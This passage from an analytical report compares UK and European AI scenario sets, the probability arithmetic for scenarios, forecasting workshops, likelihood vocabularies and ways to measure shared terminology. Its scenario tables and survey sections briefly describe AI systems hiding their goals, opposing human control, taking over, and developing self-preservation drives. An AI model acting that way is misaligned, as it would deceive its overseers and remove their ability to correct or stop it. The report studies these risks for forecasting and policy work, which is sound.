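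| Cooperation | A binding treaty; an escalating US–China race | A treaty requires at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China |

The factors missing from the European questions matter in a future where AI is very capable but laws and habits keep people from using it. The UK scales can describe this future with a high score for capability and a low one for adoption. The nine European questions would have the same answers for this future as for one in which everyone uses AI.

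The scenarios can be paired in the same way. These pairings are interpretations of the published stories and come from neither organisation:

| UK scenario | Closest European ending | What matches | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | A Bright Winter (The Plateau) | Progress slows and AI stocks fall | Many people oppose AI in Slow Burn, while in A Bright Winter it becomes an ordinary tool |
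| Open Frontier | Decentralised Mayhem (The Plateau) | Capable open-weight models bring waves of cyberattacks | Major governments ban the release of large open-weight models only in Decentralised Mayhem |
| Augmented Growth | Licensed Utopia (Diplomacy) | Dangerous incidents lead to international safety rules | A few licensed firms corner the market in Licensed Utopia |
| Transformation Economy | The Agent Economy (Big AI) | Two or three US companies dominate, and AI replaces many office workers | Growth falls in the first and rises in the second |
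| Take-Off | Loss of Control (Take-off) | AI speeds up its own development and hides its goals | Who controls AI, and whether open-weight models spread |

The scenarios in the fourth pair may differ on growth only because they describe different countries. Transformation Economy is about the British economy, whose profits flow to American companies, and The Agent Economy is about the American one, so both could be true of the same world.

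The third pair has a less obvious problem. In Diplomacy, the US and the UK lead the effort to set safety rules, but the UK scenarios leave out any policy intervention by the British government. Taken strictly, this rule excludes part of what makes Diplomacy happen. Yet Augmented Growth, one of the UK scenarios, has safety standards agreed by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, so it isn't clear even within the UK set what counts as policy intervention.

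Five European endings have no match in the table. In one of them, Hot War, the US and China fight over Taiwan with largely automated armies. A reader who used only the UK set would have to classify such a war under whichever scenario seemed closest.

### What "take-off" means in each set

The shared name is most misleading here:

| | UK Take-Off | European Take-off |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | Superintelligent by early 2029 |
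| Why progress accelerates | AI does AI research | AI does AI research |
| Who controls the leading systems | A US public-private partnership and, in China, the state | Companies with strong government support |
| Open-weight models | Notable developers stop releasing them | A Chinese company releases superintelligent ones |
| AI's goals | Hidden, and opposed to human control | Mostly good for people in one ending, hidden and dangerous in the other |
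| End of the main story | 2030 | 2032 |

The scenarios match on the speed of progress and its cause but not on the outcome, because hidden, dangerous goals are part of the UK's Take-Off scenario but appear in only one of the European scenario's two possible endings. Someone who gives the European scenario a 20% probability and considers its endings equally likely therefore gives only 10% to the version that resembles Take-Off.

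Even that version, read literally, is incompatible with the UK scenario because of the open-weight models. The UK's Take-Off is closer on state control to the European Arms Race, in which the US president brings the three leading AI companies into a secret government project.

The Centre for Future Generations also uses "take-off" in a narrower sense. One factor it considered and dropped was "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from automating half of its AI research to having superintelligence in less than a month. Its own Take-off scenario is slower. In that scenario, Özcan and colleagues have AI doing nearly all the research by the summer of 2028, and the first systems they call superintelligent appear about half a year later.

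Other projects use "take-off" for the speed of progress alone. *Definitions for Conditions*, a guide to the factors in a survey about advanced AI, lists three take-off speeds, the slowest of which takes decades or longer. It puts the "foom" scenario, in which an AI rapidly improves itself to superintelligence, under capability instead of speed, but the survey form lists it as a fourth speed. A respondent who followed the guide would therefore include "foom" when rating the chance of human-level AI, while one who followed the form could rate the two separately.

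### From a story to an event with a probability

A detailed story has a tiny probability if every detail has to come true. If a story has 20 events, and each has an 80% chance given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. The European scenarios have far more than 20 events, and their main companies are invented, so no real future could match them in every detail.

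A scenario is broader than any one story that illustrates it. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development, held a workshop for AI Pathways, a project with four scenarios for 2030. For one of them, "Pause Perdures", participants wrote a story in which terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to a treaty that bans the largest training runs. In the story, China still hasn't trained a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, by the time of the pause. That detail is already false, since the Government Office for Science reports that Chinese open-weight models have been close behind the most capable systems since January 2025. The story as written now has a probability of zero, but a lasting pause could still happen.

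There are two practical ways to widen a story into an event. One is to use a best-match rule, like the one in the Five Worlds market, and assign every future to the scenario it most resembles. The other is to draw a region around each scenario's profile and count only futures that fall inside it.

The UK scores make it possible to try both. Take an invented future in which AI surpasses experts and puts many people out of work, but does what its operators intend. It scores 5 for capability, 2 for access, 4 for security, 4 for adoption, 4 for job displacement and 1 for cooperation. To measure its distance from a scenario, add up the differences on the six scales:

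Distance from Take-Off: 0 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4

Distance from Transformation Economy: 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4

The other three scenarios are further away, so Take-Off and Transformation Economy tie for best match. Take-Off is closer if capability counts double (a distance of 4 against 6), and Transformation Economy is closer if security does (4 against 7). A best-match rule therefore needs weights, and people will choose different weights depending on whether they think "take-off" is mainly about speed or about losing control.

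Now suppose that a future belongs to a scenario only if their scores differ by at most one point on every scale. The invented future then belongs to neither, because its security score is three points from Take-Off's and its capability score is two points from Transformation Economy's. The five scenarios together cover only 1,220 of the 15,625 profiles, or about 8%, and four of those profiles belong to both Slow Burn and Open Frontier.

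The 8% is a share of the possible profiles and doesn't measure how likely they are, since some profiles are far more plausible than others. But a forecaster who used these regions would need a sixth option, "none of these", and might have to give it most of the probability. Best-match probabilities add up to 100% without that option, but they give a profile the name of a familiar scenario even when it fits that scenario poorly.

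### AI Pathways: forecasting the signs of a scenario

The AI Pathways workshop attached numbers to developments that would make a scenario more likely, not to the scenarios themselves. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute built their four scenarios from two areas of uncertainty. The first was how fast take-off would be and whether one actor or several would lead. The second was whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete.

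Experts suggested and ranked "indicators" that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers then wrote forecasting questions about government policies and company actions that could affect the top twenty or so indicators. About 20 people took part over two days, with five or six answering the average question.

One question was about how many actors would be at the forefront of transformative AI in 2030. An actor counted if its training run used at least a tenth of the computing power that had produced the transformative system. The median probability of more than ten such actors was 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy.

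Neither number is the probability of a scenario. To get one, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely the scenario is with and without the indicator. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scenario with many competing developers has a 50% chance if there are more than ten actors at the forefront and a 10% chance if there aren't. The two medians then give:

68% × 50% + 32% × 10% = about 37%

51% × 50% + 49% × 10% = about 30%

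On these figures, the policy would change the scenario's probability by about seven percentage points. The medians differ by 17 points, so anyone who treated the indicator as the scenario would overestimate the effect.

This method gives forecasters questions they can score, but a clear rule can still measure the wrong thing. The workshop counted a disaster as a "moderate catastrophe" if it led a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern. This rule is easy to check, but it depends on how readily politicians make statements. Metaculus warns against treating the forecasts as fully authoritative. Each question had only five or six forecasters, so one changed answer could move the median noticeably.

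Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* introduces a later project also called AI Pathways, with two scenarios for 2035 and its own Metaculus questions about key milestones. A citation of "the AI Pathways forecasts" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies both the project and the scenario.

### Rating each factor separately

The survey behind *Definitions for Conditions* instead asked people to rate how plausible each value of each factor was, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The 14 main factors included take-off speed, who develops the first advanced AI, and how strong international governance is. Four of them had four possible values and ten had three, which makes 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations, but a respondent had to rate only the 46 individual values.

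The organisers wanted the ratings for sorting scenarios into broad classes and told respondents that the survey wasn't for forecasting. The form did attach percentages to the words, but the ranges are too wide to give a useful probability for a whole scenario when multiplied, even if the factors were independent. "Likely" covered 61% to 90%, so if a scenario's value was "likely" on all 14 factors, the product could be anything from 0.1% to 23%. The form also defined "very likely" as 80–95% in one place and 91–100% in another, whereas climate scientists have a single agreed range for each likelihood word.

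Multiplication is valid only if the factors are independent, meaning that learning the value of one doesn't change the probability of another. The Government Office for Science says in its publication's glossary that the factors in a scenario set should be independent, but describes links between them in an annex. For example, it expects higher capability to go with lower security and more job displacement.

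Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to each of three things: very high capability, very low security and very high job displacement. Multiplying gives:

30% × 30% × 30% = 2.7%

But if this person thinks that very high capability would make very low security 70% likely, and that the two together would make very high displacement 80% likely, the correct answer is:

30% × 70% × 80% = 16.8%

That is about six times as high. A reader couldn't work this out from the three separate ratings, which are compatible with any answer from 0% to 30%.

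Assuming that factors are independent also conflicts with the discarding step of morphological analysis, because ruling out a combination means accepting that its factors are linked. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, ruled out as unrealistic an escalating US–China race without automated AI research. If a forecaster gave the race a 40% chance and automated research a 50% chance, leaving a 50% chance of no automated research, independence would give that combination a 20% chance (40% × 50%).

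Deleting the unwanted combination and scaling the rest back up to 100% doesn't solve the problem:

| Combination | After multiplying | After deleting and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research and a race | 20% | 25% |
| Automated research, no race | 30% | 37.5% |
| A race, no automated research | 20% | 0% |
| Neither | 30% | 37.5% |

The forecaster has learned nothing new, but their probability of automated research has risen from 50% to 62.5% and their probability of a race has fallen from 40% to 25%. It would be better to ask how likely a race is if AI research has been automated. An answer of 80% would fit the original figures, because 50% × 80% = 40%.

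Uuk and colleagues rate the plausibility of individual properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as tendencies or abilities of AI systems. They base each rating on the quality of the evidence and whether it supports the risk. The strongest rating any property receives is "weakly plausible". They don't combine the ratings into an overall one because nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine, and having all of them might still not be enough to cause loss of control.

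This caution is justified, and it also shows the difference between plausibility and probability. A property with little good evidence for or against it could get a weak rating and still turn out to be common. If someone had probabilities for the properties, and all of them were necessary for loss of control, then loss of control couldn't be more likely than the least likely property, whether or not the properties were independent.

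### Whether planning scenarios should have probabilities

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there, rather than about which future was most probable. This makes sense when a department is testing a plan against every scenario, because busy officials might skip a scenario labelled 3% likely, even though it could be the one in which the plan fails.

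A scenario's probability can also depend on what its readers do. The Government Office for Science, for example, recommends backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would bring it about. A fixed probability would be confusing here, since the exercise is meant to make that future more likely.

The case for probabilities is that governments have limited money and can't prepare equally for every scenario. Officials don't need probabilities to choose a plan that works in every scenario, but most plans work in some and fail in others. For those plans, officials have to judge which scenarios deserve more attention, and if the publication gives no likelihoods, they will use their own, perhaps without writing them down.

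The UK publication shows signs of this. The Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at that level, so the expectation implies that this scenario is less likely than at least some of the others. The publication also reports that the Department of Health and Social Care treated high capability as a baseline assumption and worked with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The department chose these three for their relevance, but it did not test its plans against a future in which progress slows.

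A decision often doesn't require a precise probability. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million and is useful only in Take-Off, where it would prevent £2 billion of damage. Considering only these amounts, it is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 5% (£100 million / £2 billion). Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 40% can still agree to buy it.

Even this requires them to know which futures count as Take-Off. Scenario writers can make such calculations possible without giving probabilities if they publish a date, the features a future must have to count as each scenario, and a rule for futures that fit no scenario. In this example, the essential feature would be the damage that the safeguard prevents. Under a best-match rule, a future in which AI surpassed experts and did what people intended might count as Take-Off, even though the safeguard would be useless.

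## Getting different groups to use the same terms

A definition helps two forecasters compare their numbers only if both know it. Alignment researchers, machine-learning researchers and government officials have mostly learned their terms separately. Several projects have tried to bring their vocabularies closer together with glossaries, a scale of likelihood words and plans for a standard taxonomy.

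### How far the vocabulary has spread

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts that asked how well they knew certain terms and what they believed about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. The others emailed included about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship.

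The answers form two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. These clusters are tendencies rather than separate groups. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

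The respondents may also have had different catastrophes in mind. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one said that people think it comes from rogue AI rather than from harms to society that accumulate slowly.

The best-known safety term in the survey was "the AI alignment problem", which 47% knew well or fairly well. Far fewer knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. According to the abstract, 21% of experts had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The remaining 16% or so knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

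People can hold an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the respondents (51%) agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI, so some of them must have accepted much of the idea behind instrumental convergence while knowing little or nothing about the term.

The experts who knew the safety terms least were also the least concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

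Familiarity with AI safety terms may make people more concerned about AI, but the survey can't show that it does. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so concern could lead to familiarity. Working in AI safety could increase both. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity with the term account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

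Field also ran an experiment in which respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents' opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and reading for a few minutes is very different from learning a field's vocabulary.

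### What a glossary can fix

LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Some of the terms describe the form of a system, such as "artificial general intelligence", and others describe how people might build it, how it would change society or which dangerous abilities it would have. The review separates three purposes for defining a term:

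- to build the technology, which requires a technical goal that researchers can work towards
- to study it, which requires a description of its effects on society
- to regulate it, which requires a rule that shows whether a law applies to a particular system

One definition can rarely serve every group. "AI that transforms the economy" might suit a historian, but a company about to release a model couldn't use it to work out whether it needed a licence. Groups also prefer different kinds of definition. LawAI cites a study by Krafft and colleagues in which AI researchers favoured definitions based on what a system does technically, while policymakers favoured definitions that compare systems with human performance.

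A glossary can show readers that a term has several meanings and help them choose one, but not what someone else meant by "AGI" in an interview. The review doesn't select the correct definitions, and it covers terms for AI systems rather than names of scenarios.

### Borrowing the climate panel's likelihood words

Even if two people agree on the event, they may describe its probability with words that mean different things to each of them. According to research cited in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, people's interpretations of "maybe" range from 22% to 89%. Egg Syntax (2024), in *AIS terminology proposal*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggested that AI safety researchers adopt the likelihood words of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define them as follows:

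| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues also describe the boundaries as fuzzy. They prefer a numerical range when authors have enough information to give one, and they don't want authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

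The scale works poorly for the small probabilities that matter most in debates about extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% for existential catastrophe would both count as "unlikely". The narrowest term for the first is "exceptionally unlikely", which also covers one in a million. Egg Syntax recognised this problem and thought numbers might be necessary for extreme estimates.

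Readers may not follow the scale either. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret likelihood words differently depending on how serious the consequences are. If readers take "unlikely" to mean one probability before "human extinction" and another before "a delay", a table of definitions may not correct this. One reader of the proposal suggested putting the number next to the word, as in "likely (75%)", which removes the need for a table. The proposal's author agreed in the LessWrong discussion that this was often an improvement, and that giving numbers alone is usually best.

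The IPCC's experience shows that a standard needs maintenance. In the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*, "likely" meant 66–90%, so it excluded a probability of 95%, which it now includes. According to Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, the panel's three working groups agreed on a common usage only for a later assessment. Even then, one of them rarely used the likelihood words.

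This happened in an organisation that can instruct its authors, and AI researchers have no equivalent body. Likelihood words also standardise only the probability, not the description of the event.

### A standard taxonomy as a priority for the field

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) ranks a standard taxonomy as the ninth most cost-effective priority in AI security. The taxonomy is meant to clarify how "AI security" relates to terms such as "alignment" and "control", and what "AI security" itself means, since it can refer to protecting AI systems from hackers or to AI's effect on national security. The paper doesn't propose a standard list of scenarios.

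The ranking came from a small group of experts:

1. Five interviews helped the team draw up a list of 60 possible projects.
2. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5.
3. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would require.
4. Two researchers counted the existing efforts in each area.

The team converted the five importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and averaged them. It then calculated:

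cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The taxonomy scored 15.2 for importance, far below the 46.9 of the top project, a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI. Its cost-effectiveness score of 0.51 was the tenth highest of 68 projects. It appears ninth in the published list because the team moved a higher-scoring project to the list of the most important projects.

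The conversion makes a rating of 5 worth ten times as much as a 4. The published average and spread are consistent with only one of ten people having given the taxonomy a 5. In that case, changing that one rating to a 4 would lower the taxonomy's importance to 6.2 and its cost-effectiveness to about 0.21, well outside the top ten. The ranking is therefore evidence that some experts consider the work cheap and neglected, but it doesn't show that the field considers it urgent.

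The proposed projects are still sensible. Gekker and colleagues suggest a living glossary that records competing definitions, surveys of how each community uses key terms, and workshops to find out where the communities agree. They also suggest testing whether new definitions improve people's understanding, which the other attempts described here have not done.

### Who has adopted shared terms

Researchers have begun to share categories of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, both use the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. Readers can therefore check whether companies discuss the risks that experts consider most serious.

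However, this is only modest evidence of adoption across groups, because the repository and the expert study share an author, and *Unmitigated?* describes the expert study as a companion to its own study.

Neither a common list of scenario names nor the Playbook's degrees of loss of control appear to have spread in the same way. AI safety researchers also don't seem to have generally adopted the likelihood words. About a year after the proposal was posted, AI Alignment Forum's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* listed the proposal with 15 points and one comment, though its copy on LessWrong attracted more discussion and some authors may use the scale without mentioning the post.

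### The case against fixing terms early

A fixed list can preserve a mistaken theory. LawAI cites American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the threshold six times in a decade. In another example, the Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send them through space without completing an orbit.

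A fixed list of AI scenarios could become outdated. A list fixed in 2015 would have lacked most of the scenarios in the 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, because they became prominent only a few years before the survey. LawAI similarly doubts that it is wise to settle on a single term now, because the terms in use keep changing. For example, "AGI" has partly replaced "strong AI".

Standard terms can also hide real disagreements. Suppose a committee decides that "existential catastrophe" includes a future where people live comfortably but have permanently lost power to AI. Someone who considers that future likely but acceptable would have to report a high probability of "catastrophe" or stop using the word. The committee would have settled a question of values as if it were a matter of terminology. Gekker and colleagues warn against this and recommend recording such differences instead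 of trying to remove them.

Whoever writes the definitions may benefit from them. An AI company might prefer a narrow definition of loss of control so that it has fewer incidents to report, while a campaign group might prefer a broad one so that more incidents are reported. Definitions can affect prestige as well as regulation. LawAI cites work by Murdick and colleagues in which the definition of "AI research" affected measures of which country was ahead.

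A translation table avoids much of this, because it lets each group keep its own definitions and records how they relate. For definitions that earlier sections compared, it might look like this, assuming the same cause, deadline and AI systems throughout:

| First definition | Second definition | Relation | What a probability for the first implies about the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Ord's existential catastrophe | The first is narrower | It must be at least as high |
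| Loss of control, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Loss of control, EU Code read literally | The first is narrower | It must be at least as high |
| Loss of control, *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | Loss of control, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | They overlap | Nothing without further estimates |

Nobody has to abandon a theory to use such a table, and an editor can add a row when a new definition appears. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) shows that a translation can work on a large scale. To compare the risks that developers describe with the harms in news reports, it used one taxonomy from MIT and one from Google DeepMind. The risks in MIT's repository already had labels under the MIT taxonomy. The team had a language model classify each of them under DeepMind's taxonomy as well, rather than assume that each MIT category matched one of DeepMind's. The model classified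 every risk three times, and the team kept the categories that appeared at least twice.

A translation table can't include a P(doom) given without a definition, because there is nothing to translate. Readers also have to look up several meanings in the table, and most newspaper readers won't. For public statements, one clear sentence about what would happen and by when is more useful than a table.

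Researchers can also check whether a fixed list has gaps. For *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of companies' annual reports, a language model labelled about 100 mentions of AI risk without seeing the study's list of ten categories. It produced 107 labels, which the team grouped into eight themes. Six matched a category on the list, while data governance and model ethics had no exact equivalent. The team concluded that its list left out no major theme in the sample. A similar exercise every few years could show whether a list of scenario names needed a new entry.

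### A label that two governments don't share

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two presidents had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) attributes the dialogue's name to the American side.

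The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes "superintelligence" as the Trump administration's preferred term for AI technology. This usage also conflicts with that of researchers, who use the word for AI far more capable than people. A question such as "Will superintelligence cause a serious incident by 2028?" could therefore refer to today's systems or to systems that don't exist yet.

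The difference hasn't prevented cooperation. By November, the governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. For this work, the important definition is that of a "serious incident", because if the two sides disagree about it, one may wait for a warning that the other sees no reason to send.

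### Measuring whether people share a vocabulary

A sorting test could show whether people from different groups already use scenario names in the same way. Independent readers would each receive the same written futures and file them under a list of names. Simply counting how often they agree would be misleading, because two readers who both call almost everything a "takeover" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

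κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of futures on which two readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each name. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In an invented example, readers A and B sort 40 futures:

| | B: takeover | B: gradual disempowerment | B: neither | Total for A |
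|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: takeover | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| A: gradual disempowerment | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| A: neither | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total for B | 16 | 12 | 12 | 40 |

They agree on 12 + 6 + 9 = 27 futures, or 67.5%. Each reader uses "takeover" for 40% of the futures and each of the other options for 30%, so chance agreement is:

p_e = 40% × 40% + 30% × 30% + 30% × 30% = 34%

κ = (67.5% − 34%) / (100% − 34%) = about 0.51

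More than half of the researchers' 13 disagreements are between takeover and gradual disempowerment. Merging those two names would raise agreement to 85% and kappa to about 0.64, which is "substantial" agreement by a common convention. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) applies the same convention to a similar value.

Correcting for chance can change which category seems more consistently labelled. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), two people labelled sentences from company filings. They agreed on 95.5% of the labels for reputational risks and 90% for legal risks, but kappa was lower for reputational risks (0.75) than for legal ones (0.80). Those figures imply chance agreement of about 82% for reputational risks and 50% for legal ones.

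No published study appears to have run this test on named AI futures such as takeover or loss of control. The nearest equivalent is in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in dangerous situations. Two members of the research team sorted 30 scenarios into six types of strategic game and agreed on 26 (a kappa of 0.84). Outsiders deciding which futures fit a term like "takeover" would probably agree less, because the games in *GT-HarmBench* have mathematical definitions, its scenarios were written to fit them, and both readers belonged to the project.

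Other studies give reason to expect lower agreement. For *Unmitigated?*, people decided only whether a passage acknowledged an AI risk, and kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. In *Farsight* (2024), raters read descriptions of AI harms and judged how likely and how severe the harms were. The average kappas were 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, which is little better than chance. Those raters were giving opinions about the harms rather than naming them, so their disagreement doesn't show that they misunderstood the descriptions.

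Professional background may matter too. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) had researchers from several disciplines rate four written AI risk scenarios. They broadly agreed on which were riskier and which were closer in time, but governance researchers saw the scenarios as more imminent than other researchers did. A sorting test should therefore compare readers across groups as well as within them. If alignment researchers agree with one another but not with officials, an average across all readers would hide the disagreement.

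A feasible version might use 60 short descriptions of futures and ten readers from each of four groups: alignment researchers, machine-learning researchers, forecasters and officials. The descriptions should include hard cases, such as people who live comfortably without power, or a world war that stops AI development, because easy cases alone would produce a misleadingly high kappa. Readers should work alone, since Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Readers should also be able to answer "none of these" or "more than one".

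Half the readers in each group, chosen at random, would see only the names, and the other half would also see written definitions. If kappa is much higher with definitions, publishing them with every forecast would solve much of the problem. If it stays low, the definitions need work, and the futures readers disagreed on would show which boundaries to rewrite first.
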